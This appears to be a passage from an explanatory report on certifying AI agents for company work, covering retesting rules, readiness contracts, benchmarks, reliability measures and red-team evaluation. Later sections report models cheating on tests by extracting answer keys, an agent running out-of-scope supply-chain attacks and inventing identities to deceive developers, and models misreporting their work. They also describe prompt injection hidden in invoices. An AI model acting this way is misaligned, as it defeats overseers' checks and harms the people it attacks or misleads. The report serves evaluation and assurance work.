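Chatrath and colleagues include rules for such changes in READY, their procedure for certifying an agent together with its human reviewers. They tie each result to a record of the exact model, software, test cases and scoring method behind it. What the company must repeat depends on which part has changed:

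1. If only the assumptions change, such as the reliability target or the cost of review, the company recomputes the result from existing records.
2. If the definition of success changes, it re-scores the saved runs, provided they contain everything the new definition requires.
3. If the agent, its tools, its environment or the population of cases changes materially, it runs the agent again and repeats the whole qualification.

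Applied to refunds, the rules might work as follows:

| Change | Rule | What the company does |
|---|---|---|
| The finance director raises the target from 98 to 99 per cent | Recompute | Calculates from saved results how many claims clerks must review |
| A correct refund without an explanation now counts as a failure | Re-score | Checks the saved letters to customers, and reruns any case whose letter is missing |
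| The supplier replaces the model | Re-run | Tests the new version on new claims |
| The returns window shrinks from 30 days to 14 | Re-run | Changes the instructions and works out new correct answers |
| Tracking data comes from a new courier | Re-run | Tests claims that use the new data |
| The shop admits business customers | Re-run | Adds claims from business customers to the test |

If the target changes, the company can safely reuse its records to check whether the existing threshold for human review meets the new target. If it doesn't, the company can use the same records to choose another threshold, but needs new claims to qualify that threshold.

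The word "materially" is also open to dispute. Correcting a spelling mistake in the agent's instructions probably changes nothing, but adding one sentence about damaged goods could affect hundreds of claims. A developer who wants to avoid a retest has a reason to call every change minor, so someone else should decide which changes are material. Chatrath and colleagues' clinical study compared sixteen fixed agents and did not follow any of them through an update, so these rules have not yet been tested in a trial.

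The company can apply such rules only to changes it knows about, and a supplier may alter a model or a data field without telling it. An expiry date limits how long such a change can go unnoticed, which is one reason for schemes such as AIUC-1 to repeat their technical tests every quarter. But if the company relies on the expiry date alone, a change made soon after the certificate is issued can leave it out of date for almost the whole period.

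### Readiness contracts

*Toward Continuous Assurance for the Democratization of AI Agent Creation in Industry* (Levy and Berger, July 2026) proposes more frequent checks for agents that office staff build themselves without programming. At a large aerospace company, members of the legal department had built an agent that began to handle sensitive work. When someone asked how the department would find out if the agent stopped working properly, nobody could answer.

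Their proposal starts with a map of everything the agent depends on, from its model to its access permissions. A *readiness contract* then lists the minimum conditions under which the agent counts as fit for use. Software checks these conditions on a schedule and after relevant changes, classifies any failure and alerts the agent's owner. For an important agent, a failure can also restrict its use until someone has fixed the problem. The paper's example is an agent that extracts information from technical documents. Adapted to refunds, its five conditions would be:

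1. The agent can reach the order database and the returns policy.
2. A test question about the returns window brings up the current policy and not last year's.
3. The payment system accepts a test refund and returns the expected fields.
4. The agent's decisions include an order number, a sum and a reason.
5. A named member of staff is responsible for the agent and still works at the company.

These checks use few enough resources to run every night, and they could catch a broken connection hours before the first customer complains. They don't show whether the agent believes too many false stories. Levy and Berger state that the aim is to detect operational failures early, not to prove that an agent's answers are correct. The weekly sample is therefore still necessary when an agent passes a readiness check.

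Levy and Berger built a prototype auditor as a customised version of ChatGPT and tried it on six scenarios, such as a missing document, a tool error and an agent without an owner. Its findings matched the expected ones in all six. However, Levy and Berger wrote both the scenarios and the expected findings, and they did not measure how many faults the auditor would miss or how often it would raise a false alarm. The prototype also needs an outside scheduler to run continuously. Usefully, it reports "unknown" when it lacks evidence, for example when it can't determine how recent a source is. But the auditor depends on a language model too, so an update could impair it along with the agents it checks.

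### Authority that follows the evidence

Under a readiness contract, a failed check leads to a warning or a temporary restriction. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, November 2026) proposes that software recalculate the agent's authority whenever relevant evidence changes. The organisation first sets a limit that the agent's authority can never exceed. Within that limit, the agent's current authority depends on which evidence is still valid.

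Evidence must be valid, which includes not having expired, and it must apply to present conditions. A refund test from June may still be valid in December, but if it included no Christmas gifts, it may not apply to the refund requests that arrive after the holidays. Software works out which claims about the agent the remaining evidence supports, and the organisation's policy sets the agent's limits based on those claims. The agent's refund limit might drop from 200 euros to 50, or the agent might have to ask for approval, until new evidence allows its authority to be restored.

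A reduction in the agent's authority must also apply to actions already under way. Suppose the agent obtains permission for a 180-euro refund at 16:00, the payment waits in a queue, and at 16:05 the limit falls to 50 euros. Shajari numbers each state of the agent's authority and attaches the number, called an epoch, to every permission. The number goes up whenever the authority changes, so the payment system can recognise and reject the older permission.

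Shajari tested this with a trading program connected to a simulated broker. In one scenario, the market moved outside the conditions in which the agent had been evaluated. The agent's maximum order fell from $10,000 to $1,000, and it lost its permission to trade live. It regained its earlier authority when the market returned to normal. In other scenarios, the software rejected an order with an outdated epoch before it reached the broker, and correctly ignored a change to a dashboard's colours. Two organisations with different policies derived limits of $1,000 and $5,000 from the same evidence.

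These were controlled tests of the program's logic in one field, with no real money. They did not cover raising an agent's authority above its starting level or reducing it because its behaviour had worsened, and the refund company would need both. Shajari also acknowledges that the system can't respond to a change it hasn't observed, and that evidence may be misleading if an agent behaves differently when it detects a test.

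The calculation took about four millionths of a second in a separate benchmark, excluding the time needed to gather evidence. For refunds, the evidence would come mostly from the clerks' weekly sample, so a rise in the error rate to 6 per cent would still take almost two weeks to detect on average. Automatic authorisation would shorten only the time between the alarm and the lower limit taking effect.

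### How often to retest

More frequent tests reduce the time a stale certificate stays in force, but they cost money and cause false alarms. Levy and Berger recommend light checks for informal office helpers and stricter ones for agents that handle legal, financial or customer-facing work. The cost also depends on the kind of test. The company can rerun the 310 prepared claims from its checklist automatically, because it already has the right answers. But if it runs them every night, the developer can tune the agent to those claims.

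A person must work out the right decision for each new claim. At five minutes per claim, a clerk needs about 25 hours to prepare the 299 cases that an agent must handle without error to support a failure rate below 1 per cent. Repeating this every quarter would be practical for refunds, but an agent that errs on one claim in 1,000 would have only a 30 per cent chance of passing four times in a row. Using 628 cases and permitting two failures raises its chance of passing all four to 90 per cent, but takes about twice as much of the clerk's time.

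Functions with few cases are harder to certify. Collecting 299 staff account requests takes 100 days, so if the supplier replaces the model every three months, the agent can never qualify for account access on real cases alone. The company could ask the supplier to keep one version available for a fixed period and to announce changes in advance. Without such an agreement, a person should continue to approve each request, because an unlimited certificate for account access would be based mostly on cases handled by models the agent no longer uses.

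## What benchmarks show compared with supervised work

A company that needs 100 days to collect enough real account requests may prefer a test that runs overnight, such as a *benchmark*. Researchers use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, to compare systems. For example, in τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench, an agent serves simulated airline and shop customers and again passes or fails based on the final state of the database.

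A benchmark score estimates how often one version of an agent, with particular tools and instructions, succeeds on tasks like those in the benchmark. Supervised work estimates how often the agent decides a company's own cases correctly, according to the people who check its decisions. An agent can do well on one and badly on the other.

### What a benchmark makes easier

A benchmark can detect small differences between agents because it gives them all the same tasks. Suppose the company tries two agents on the same 400 claims. Both are right on 350 and both are wrong on 20. Of the other 30, the first agent gets 22 right and the second gets 8. Their scores are 93 and 89.5 per cent. If the agents were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about 1.6 per cent of the time. If each agent had instead handled a separate set of 400 claims, as it would in live work, chance would produce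 a gap at least as large as the one in their scores about 8 per cent of the time, since one agent might have received easier claims.

Simulation, like shadow operation, can give two agents the same claims, but in a simulation the agent also changes the database and the simulated customer replies. Because mistakes harm nobody, an examiner can make the payment system fail halfway through a refund 30 times in an afternoon, which no company would do to its customers. The examiner can also repeat the whole test whenever the supplier changes the model, which takes little beyond computing time.

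### What a benchmark leaves out

τ-bench tests agents on policies written for the benchmark, so an agent can apply them perfectly and still misread a household-goods company's rule on returning part of a discounted set. Similarly, Doctronic's system agreed with clinicians 99.2 per cent of the time in urgent care, but it could still make mistakes when renewing prescriptions, which is a different decision.

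A benchmark's mix of tasks also differs from a company's, and this can reverse the ranking of two agents. Suppose half the tasks in a benchmark are simple and half are awkward, while 95 per cent of the company's claims are simple:

| | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
| Success on simple claims | 98 per cent | 92 per cent |
| Success on awkward claims | 70 per cent | 84 per cent |
| Benchmark score | 84 per cent | 88 per cent |
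| Success on the company's claims | 96.6 per cent | 91.6 per cent |

The second agent scores higher on the benchmark but would make more than twice as many mistakes at work. If the benchmark publishes a score for each kind of task, a company that knows its own mix of tasks can correct for this, except for kinds of claim that the benchmark doesn't contain.

τ-bench has no human reviewers, so its scores don't show how many of an agent's mistakes a reviewer would catch or how much of the reviewer's time the agent would need. The READY study found that this time can differ between equally accurate agents. The scoring rule also doesn't account for the consequences of a mistake. A refund that is one cent too large and a refund to someone who never bought a ticket both leave the database in the wrong state, and each counts as one failure.

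The company can recover part of what is missing by building its own benchmark. The 310 prepared claims on its checklist already form one that uses the company's rules and answers. If staff draw the claims at random from last year's files, the mix of claims will also be right. But a fixed set of files can't reproduce a tired clerk or a fraudster who changes tactics after the first refusal.

### Two agents that both average 80 per cent

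A benchmark can run the same task many times to test whether an agent decides it consistently. Supervised work seldom shows this, because a real customer files a claim only once.

Consider two agents that both solve 80 per cent of tasks on average. The steady agent always solves the same 80 per cent and always fails on the rest. The erratic agent has an 80 per cent chance of success on every task, each time it tries. On a single run, nobody could tell them apart. Over five runs of a randomly chosen task, they look very different:

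| | Steady agent | Erratic agent |
|---|---|---|
| Average success | 80 per cent | 80 per cent |
| Succeeds at least once in five runs | 80 per cent | 99.97 per cent |
| Succeeds five times running | 80 per cent | 33 per cent |
| Outcome consistency | 1 | 0.36 |

The second row, which researchers call pass@5, is close to a measure of capability, and the third, pass^5, is closer to a measure of reliability. A developer who published only pass@5 could make the erratic agent look almost perfect.

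The last row uses a measure from *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, a Princeton University study by Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026). The measure is the average over all tasks of (2p − 1)², where p is the share of a task's runs that succeed. A task that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and a task that succeeds half the time scores 0. For the erratic agent, p is 0.8, so the score is 0.6², or 0.36.

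With only five runs per task, the measured score will usually be higher than that. The erratic agent will solve some tasks five times out of five by luck, which makes it look perfectly consistent on those tasks, and it would score about 0.49 on average. An agent that tossed a coin on every task would score 0.2 instead of 0. A company that sets a minimum score should also fix the number of runs, because fewer runs can raise an agent's score.

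An earlier version of the formula had the opposite fault. According to Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the website that accompanies the study, it scored a task 0 unless all its runs agreed, even if four out of five did. Four readers noticed the mistake, and the researchers corrected it in the final paper. Consistency scores from the first draft are too low to be comparable with current ones.

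On 100 different claims, the steady and the erratic agent would each make about 20 mistakes, but the remedies differ. If the steady agent's failures all involve discounted sets, the company can send those claims to a clerk and let the agent settle the others. The erratic agent's failures don't fall into a group that the company could exclude, and two customers with identical claims may get different answers. Repeated attempts wouldn't help the steady agent, but the company could have the erratic agent decide each claim several times before paying. If the erratic agent's errors are independent and the decision is a simple yes or no, taking the majority of three attempts raises its success rate to 90 per cent, and the majority of five raises it to 94 per cent.

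### The Princeton reliability study

Rabanser and colleagues took four dimensions of reliability from fields such as aviation and nuclear power, and defined twelve measures for them:

| Dimension | What the measures capture | What they could reveal about a refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency (4) | Whether repeated runs have the same outcome, use the same kinds of action, take them in the same order and cost about the same | It approves a claim on Monday and refuses the same claim on Tuesday |
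| Robustness (3) | How much success the agent keeps when tools fail, data formats change or someone rewords the request | It misreads the date after the courier changes its format |
| Predictability (3) | Whether the agent's stated confidence matches its success rate, whether it is higher for right answers than for wrong ones, and both combined | It is 95 per cent sure of a refund that it should have refused |
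| Safety (2) | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how serious the breaches are | It skips the identity check |

They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. They used 165 questions from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench. The GAIA questions require an agent to search the web, run code and read files. Each model attempted each task five times, for a total of 14,325 runs, not counting the variations. The refund agent would need 36 days to handle that many customers.

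The researchers then reworded each task in five ways, adding the typing errors and abbreviations that real users produce. They made about a fifth of the tool calls fail, and changed the format of dates, field names and replies. After each task, they asked the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. GPT-4o, an older language model, read the records and marked breaches of the rules.

Rabanser and colleagues average consistency, robustness and predictability to get an overall reliability score. They report safety separately because averaging it in could hide rare but serious harm.

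### Small gains in 24 months

Accuracy rose steadily over the 24 months of model releases, while overall reliability improved only a little. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench but barely on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than the models they replaced. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that consistent behaviour is easier in τ-bench's structured airline setting than on the open web, though the benchmarks also differ in other ways.

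Three models show the pattern on the airline tasks. The figures come from the *Claude 3 Haiku*, *GPT-5.2* and *GPT-5.5* pages of Princeton University's tracker.

| | Claude 3 Haiku, March 2024 | GPT-5.2, December 2025 | GPT-5.5, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 20.5 per cent | 60.3 per cent | 79.5 per cent |
| Outcome consistency | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Calibration | 0.33 | 0.73 | 0.89 |
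| Discrimination | 0.41 | 0.57 | 0.72 |
| Robustness | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| Overall reliability | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.89 |

From GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.5, accuracy rose by 19 percentage points and outcome consistency rose by 0.03, to 0.83. An agent would score 0.83 if one run in five ended differently from the other four on about seven of the 26 tasks, and all runs ended the same way on the rest. GPT-5.2's score corresponds to about eight such tasks. GPT-5.5 is therefore much closer to the steady agent than to the erratic one, but roughly a quarter of its tasks could still end differently if run again. Across both benchmarks, the 15 models' consistency scores ranged from 0.55 to 0.87. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to approach a task.

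*Calibration* is the match between an agent's stated confidence and its success rate, and it improved the most. *Discrimination* is whether the agent is more confident when it is right than when it is wrong, and here progress was uneven. It generally improved on τ-bench but stagnated or declined on GAIA. An agent that claims 80 per cent confidence on every refund, and is right on 80 per cent, is perfectly calibrated, yet its confidence gives a clerk no help in choosing which refunds to check. A company that uses a confidence threshold to decide what people review needs discrimination. (The paper is not fully consistent about the airline tasks. One caption describes all agents as severely overconfident there, which is hard to square with GPT-5.5's calibration of 0.89.)

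Most models handled failing tools and changed formats well. Rewording the task caused more trouble, especially on GAIA, where several models lost a good deal of accuracy. On the airline tasks, most leading models kept nearly all of their accuracy. Rabanser and colleagues think this is because the set of possible actions is limited, so an agent that reads a request slightly differently still takes the same few steps.

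Recent models also broke fewer rules. The most common breach, according to Princeton University's *Key Findings*, was a wrong charge or refund, which is what the household-goods company has to worry about. Despite a safety score of 0.96, GPT-5.5 broke at least one rule in about one in 16 airline tasks.

### Reading the scores with care

Claude 3 Haiku fails four in five airline tasks, yet its overall reliability is 0.70. It is consistent largely because it keeps failing the same tasks. It also has the highest robustness of the three models, because robustness is the share of its normal success rate that an agent keeps under a disturbance, and Haiku's normal rate is low. A company should set a minimum accuracy first and compare reliability only among the agents that meet it.

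Predictability, on the other hand, can rise simply because accuracy does. The overall score measures predictability with the Brier score, which is 1 minus the average squared gap between stated confidence and the result (1 for success, 0 for failure). If GPT-5.5 had stated 79.5 per cent confidence on every task, it would have scored 0.837. It scored 0.844, so varying its confidence from task to task added almost nothing. An agent that is right 95 per cent of the time would score 0.95 by stating 95 per cent confidence every time. Rabanser and colleagues designed their measures so that better accuracy would not automatically mean better reliability, but this one only partly achieves that.

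The sample is also small. By the zero-failure formula used for refunds, an agent that solved all 26 airline tasks could still fail on up to 10.9 per cent of such tasks. Running each task five times doesn't lower that limit. A difference of 0.03 in consistency could easily be chance.

Rabanser and colleagues list further limits of their study. Its two benchmarks cover a narrow part of what agents do. The researchers used one set of supporting software for each benchmark, and other software might give different results. A language model judged the safety of the runs, and it made some errors. The choice of measures was partly subjective. Where a model allowed it, the researchers turned off the setting that makes its answers vary, so ordinary users may see less consistent behaviour. The newest model in the study dates from May 2026, so the results don't cover later ones such as Claude Opus 5.

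### Would enough capability make reliability redundant?

Rabanser and colleagues argue that developers of present agents should not concentrate on accuracy and expect reliability to follow, because two agents with the same accuracy can fail in very different ways. They accept that an agent that is always right would also be consistent, robust and predictable.

The arithmetic of repeated runs shows how quickly the difference shrinks as accuracy rises:

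| Average success | Steady agent, five in a row | Erratic agent, five in a row |
|---|---|---|
| 80 per cent | 80 per cent | 33 per cent |
| 90 per cent | 90 per cent | 59 per cent |
| 99 per cent | 99 per cent | 95 per cent |
| 99.9 per cent | 99.9 per cent | 99.5 per cent |

If an agent is 99 per cent accurate, its consistency hardly matters for a refund of 20 euros. For high-stakes work without supervision, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan write in *New Paper*, a post about the study, that reliability stops being a separate problem at 99.9 to 99.999 per cent accuracy. An agent handling 400 refunds a day would make one mistake every two and a half days at the lower figure and one every 250 days at the higher. They doubt that agents based on language models are on course to reach this range.

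They also acknowledge that they might be wrong about the pace, because agents would be fully reliable in about three years if reliability kept improving at a constant rate. They expect progress to slow instead, with going from 99 to 99.9 per cent as hard as going from 90 to 99. Their study can't settle this because no model in it came near 99 per cent.

Even a very high success rate would not show how serious the remaining mistakes are, so the company would have to measure that separately.

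### When the answer key is wrong

Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of the original 50 airline tasks because the other 24 were faulty. Princeton University's *Benchmark*, a page on the original set, lists wrong answer keys, contradictory policies and ambiguous descriptions among the faults. An agent could follow the policy on such a task and still fail.

Excluding the faulty tasks raises scores substantially. GPT-5.2, at its highest reasoning setting, succeeded on 51.6 per cent of runs over all 50 tasks, according to Princeton University's *GPT-5.2 (xhigh)*. Princeton University puts its success rate on the 26 sound tasks at 67.7 per cent. Faulty marking may not explain the whole gap, since some of the other 24 tasks may also have been harder. The agent's calibration also rose, from 0.68 to 0.81, which fits the fact that a wrong answer key makes an agent look overconfident when it is confident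 and right.

Researchers have found similar faults in other benchmarks, including BIRD, which tests how well a model translates questions into database queries. According to *SALUS* (2026), a manual check of 200 randomly chosen BIRD tasks found errors in 68, or 34 per cent. BIRD's maintainers had issued a corrected version in November 2025, but it changed only 21 of the 68. If the right answer were marked wrong on every faulty task, a perfect model would score 66 per cent, and a model could score 80 per cent only by reproducing some of the errors.

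Small technical details can distort a benchmark's scores as much as wrong answers in its key. *WorkBench Revisited* (2026) documents corrections to a benchmark of office work. In ten tasks that asked the agent to send an email, the instructions and the answer key represented line breaks differently, so an agent that copied the text faithfully failed all ten. Other tasks required the agent to find the colleague with the fewest assigned tasks, which no agent could do reliably because the search tool returned at most five results and no tool listed the staff.

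Careful designers catch many such faults before release. Human reviewers checked all 580 tasks in *τ-Emotion-Bench* (2026), which covers ten kinds of customer service, and found 101 that needed correction. A person also completed some of the tasks that every model had failed, which showed that those tasks were possible.

Wrong answer keys matter more as agents improve. If 2 per cent of the keys are wrong, an agent that fails on 20 per cent of tasks will still have a measured failure rate close to its true one. An agent that fails on 1 per cent will appear to fail on about 3 per cent, and the company may reject a good agent. Reviewers in supervised work make mistakes too, but a hurried judgement made months earlier is much harder to reconstruct than a benchmark error, which anyone can later find in the files and correct before re-scoring the saved runs.

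### When the agent cheats

An agent can also pass a task without doing the work. In June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. METR defines cheating as exploiting faults in the test or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests used to mark it. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

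METR's main measure is the 50 per cent time horizon. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes the procedure: the model attempts more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day, and METR calculates the length of task that the model would complete half the time. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the result depended almost entirely on how METR counted the cheating:

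| Treatment of runs with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure |

A model that cheated on a task might also have been able to solve it honestly, so counting every cheating run as a failure may understate its ability. Counting these runs as successes treats finding the answer key as equal to doing the work. Leaving them out removed all the data for several of the longest tasks, which is why the middle estimate has such a wide range.

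METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. It judged from other test scores and the general trend that the model was not far ahead of its competitors. OpenAI supplied those scores and had the right to review and approve the post, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions. METR warns readers not to treat the arrangement as formal oversight.

The cheating may matter more than the time horizon to a company deciding whether to give an agent authority, because an agent that looks for the answer key in a test may also look for shortcuts in a payment system. Examiners should read the run records as well as the scores, and report any forbidden shortcut as a separate finding.

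Some shortcuts exist because of how examiners set up the test. The Princeton researchers found that their GAIA agent had access to a folder containing the answers. File names also revealed which benchmark it was taking, and it could look up answers on websites that had copied the test. The researchers removed all three shortcuts before the final results. Princeton University's *TAU-bench Airline* describes an earlier case in which researchers withdrew an agent's results because its instructions included examples from the test. The household-goods company should keep the answers to its 310 claims on a system that the agent can't access.

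### Examination scores and supervisors' ratings

Medicine offers evidence on whether a standard test or a supervisor's opinion better predicts how people will work. *Associations of Internal Medicine Residency Milestone Ratings and Certification Examination Scores* (Gray, Vandergrift and colleagues, 2024) compared the two for newly trained physicians who treat hospital patients. Supervisors give each physician "milestone" ratings at the end of residency, the years of supervised training after medical school. The physicians also take a certification exam set by the American Board of Internal Medicine (ABIM).

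The study compared both results with what later happened to the physicians' patients. It covered 6,898 physicians and 455,120 hospital stays between 2017 and 2019, paid for by Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people. Becker's Hospital Review reports that exam scores in the top quarter were associated with an 8 per cent reduction in deaths within seven days and a 9.3 per cent reduction in readmissions. Neither the supervisors' overall ratings nor their ratings of medical knowledge were associated with either outcome.

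These are relative reductions. If 35 patients in 1,000 would otherwise die within a week, an 8 per cent reduction means about three fewer deaths. That is a worthwhile difference across a hospital, but we can infer little from it about any one physician.

ABIM's *Certification Exam Scores for New Doctors are Associated with Fewer Deaths* (2024) claims that one can "draw a straight line" from good exam results to good patient outcomes. ABIM sets the exam and benefits from this conclusion. The study is observational, so it can't show that what the exam measures kept patients alive, because physicians with high scores may differ from their colleagues in other ways.

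Every physician in the study had completed supervised training, so the result does not show that such training is unnecessary either. Supervisors had spent years correcting their mistakes and had probably stopped some of the weakest trainees from finishing. The exam predicted differences among those who finished. The comparable finding for agents would be that a benchmark helps to rank those that have already passed supervised practice.

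The researchers told Medical Xpress (2024) that supervisors' ratings could still be valuable as a periodic assessment of trainees. *Correlations among evaluation systems of US internal medicine residents* (Hussaini and Milligan, 2016) summarises an earlier study in which milestone ratings appeared better at detecting problems with professional conduct. A written exam is unlikely to identify a physician who is rude to nurses or ignores calls at night. A benchmark may likewise miss an agent that answers correctly but drives customers away.

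For agents, the study is a reason not to assume that evidence gathered closer to the job is better. One possible reason for the result is that everyone took the same exam, while each supervisor applied a personal standard to different trainees with different patients. Benchmarks also give every agent the same test, but they may not predict performance as well as the exam did, because an agent that is good at one skill need not be good at related ones, as a physician tends to be. An agent may also have seen the questions during training.

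Researchers could test this directly by recording benchmark scores and supervised results for many agents, then counting the serious mistakes each one makes in service. They would need far more agents than the 15 models in the Princeton study, and companies willing to share their incident records.

Until then, a company can at least avoid collecting the kind of evidence that failed to predict patient outcomes, such as a supervisor's general impression at the end of the month that the refund agent is "good". A blind review of 400 randomly chosen claims is much closer to an exam that uses the company's own cases as questions.

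## What red-team evaluation shows compared with supervised work

A blind review of 400 random claims shows how an agent treats ordinary customers, but very few of them will be trying to trick it. Suppose the company's invoice agent handles 300 normal invoices without an error. The zero-failure formula puts its failure rate on such invoices at about 1 per cent at most. A week later, the agent receives an invoice containing a hidden instruction to pay a different account, and it obeys. If one invoice in 5,000 contains such an instruction, a sample of 300 has a 94 per cent chance of including none.

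A *red-team evaluation* is a test in which people or programs try to make a system fail or break its rules. One method is an *indirect prompt injection*, in which the attacker hides instructions in something the agent will read, such as a supplier's document, rather than addressing the agent directly. This can work because a language model receives its employer's instructions and the supplier's document as one stretch of text, and can treat part of the document as an instruction.

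### Error rates and attack success rates

The error rate in supervised practice is the share of arriving cases that the agent gets wrong, whereas a red team's success rate is the share of its attacks that work, and the team chooses which attacks to try. Suppose a red team sends the invoice agent 2,000 hostile documents and 40 of them work, an attack success rate of 2 per cent. If one real invoice in 5,000 is hostile and 2 per cent of those succeed, the agent will obey a fraudster once in 250,000 invoices. But if fraudsters copy one of the 40 documents that worked, almost every hostile invoice may succeed, and the agent would then obey a fraudster about once in 5,000 invoices. That rate rises further once fraudsters see that the attack works and send more.

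Attackers can also try again. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the average share of indirect injection attempts that its model resisted rose from 96.23 to 99.79 per cent. The table shows what these rates would mean for a persistent attacker if every attempt were independent:

| Attempts | Chance of at least one success at 96.23 per cent resistance | Chance of at least one success at 99.79 per cent resistance |
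|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 per cent | 0.2 per cent |
| 10 | 32 per cent | 2 per cent |
| 100 | 98 per cent | 19 per cent |
| 1,000 | Almost certain | 88 per cent |

The improvement is large, but the attacker at the higher rate still has better than even odds after 330 attempts. Real attempts are not independent. A model that ignores an instruction once will often ignore it again, which helps the company, but an attacker who learns from each failure does better than the table suggests. OpenAI therefore also reports results for *jailbreaks*, prompts meant to get around a model's refusals, by the number of attempts the attacker gets. The model succeeds only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them.

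A poor result on a hard test does not show how often an agent will make errors in everyday use. OpenAI builds some of its safety tests from cases that earlier models handled badly, and warns that the error rates do not represent average use.

### Public competitions and a government test

Gray Swan, a company that develops red-teaming tools, runs public competitions in which anyone can attack AI agents. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes one in which participants competed for money to make 22 agents break their rules in 44 realistic scenarios. More than 60,000 of their 1.8 million attacks succeeded. In one example, a user led a medical assistant over several messages to open and disclose another patient's records. The household-goods company's agent could make a similar mistake with a colleague's account.

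The success rate of about one in 30 understates the risk, because many of the failed attempts came from people still working out what would succeed. When the researchers tried a collection of strong attacks on 19 models, nearly all the models broke most of the rules tested within 10 to 100 attempts. Those models are now old, and the rate for current models may be much lower.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) is about hidden instructions aimed at agents that use tools, write code or operate a computer. The researchers kept 2,679 successful attacks from another Gray Swan competition, covering 41 kinds of forbidden behaviour, with up to nine attacks for each pairing of model and behaviour. Some pairings had no successful attacks. A company therefore can't tell from whether an agent resists one kind of forbidden behaviour whether it will resist the others.

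A stored set of attacks can show whether an update has reopened an old weakness. It can't include attacks that haven't been invented yet, so Gray Swan keeps repeating the contest. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which the AI developer Reflection published about its own model, Gray Swan held six rounds between late 2025 and August 2026. Gray Swan built the contest with the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), its US counterpart CAISI and several large developers. Participants try to cause harms such as unintended financial transactions, the main danger for an agent that pays invoices.

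A small expert team can find flaws that a crowd would miss. In July 2025, CAISI specialists tested ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates websites for its user. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the team found two security flaws and at first considered them useless to an attacker. The team then combined the flaws with an attack that hijacked the agent, and the combination worked about half the time. It could have let an attacker control the computer systems that the agent could reach in that session and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in.

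### Does the agent stay within its authority?

An agent can exceed its authority even when nobody is attacking it, because a forbidden route leads to the goal. To test for this, an examiner gives the agent a task, states what is out of bounds and leaves a forbidden route open.

AISI red-teamed GPT-6 Astra before its public release, giving the agent a cybersecurity task with a limited set of permitted targets. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that in 29.2 per cent of runs, the agent completed a *supply-chain attack* against targets outside that set, planting harmful code in software that other people rely on. It also invented identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to dispute accurate security reviews. The agent still occasionally completed such attacks after AISI rewrote the instructions to state that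 only the listed, local parts of the environment were in scope.

AISI ran the test in a simulated situation that invited hacking, and had switched off the classifiers that OpenAI uses to block such activity. The 29.2 per cent figure therefore does not estimate how often the released product would attack anyone.

GPT-6 Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which the two older models in the test never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement. The model sometimes took this as approval, even when it noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic. Similar replies are common in offices, including out-of-office messages, ticket confirmations and a hurried "whatever you think best" from a manager.

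OpenAI had run a scope test of its own. It modelled the test on the Hugging Face incident and gave its models difficult or impossible tasks, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra, Its Most Advanced And Aligned AI Model Yet* (2026). The two tests rank the same models in opposite orders:

| Model | Completed an out-of-scope attack in AISI's test | Exceeded its scope in OpenAI's test |
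|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0 per cent | No figure reported |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3 per cent | 48 per cent |
| GPT-6 Astra | 29.2 per cent | 0 per cent |

OpenAI's test used some of the hardest problems from ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks in which an agent proves its success by retrieving a piece of data called a flag. The test also offered a shortcut, a second flag placed in the surrounding test software. An agent could leave that flag alone and still attack other people's code when a task leads there. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a post on the forum LessWrong, doubts the clean result because the model may have recognised the test. Either possibility is a reason to try several kinds of temptation before concluding that an agent respects limits in general.

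For the invoice agent, one test case could combine an urgent bill that lacks the supplier's bank details with an administrator's password left in a shared folder. The agent should escalate the bill to a person. In a second version, the agent's question to the finance office gets an automatic reply. The examiner counts a breach if the tool records show that the agent used the password, even if it escalated afterwards. As on the refund checklist, the test also needs a few similar bills with complete details, which the agent should handle without escalating.

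Results of this kind led OpenAI to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, a decision it announced on 28 September 2026. It had planned to release the model in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its scope and authorisation, or on how it reported its work to the user. In some tests, the model misdescribed what it had done.

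The model had also become better at finishing tasks. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, it gave up less often, but it carried on without asking and sometimes used outside tools when that could be unsafe. Jain said the two were difficult to balance. A company that scored models only on completed invoices might have preferred this one to its predecessor.

OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. According to its safety report, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new model performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most tests of this kind but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work.

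### When a test does real damage

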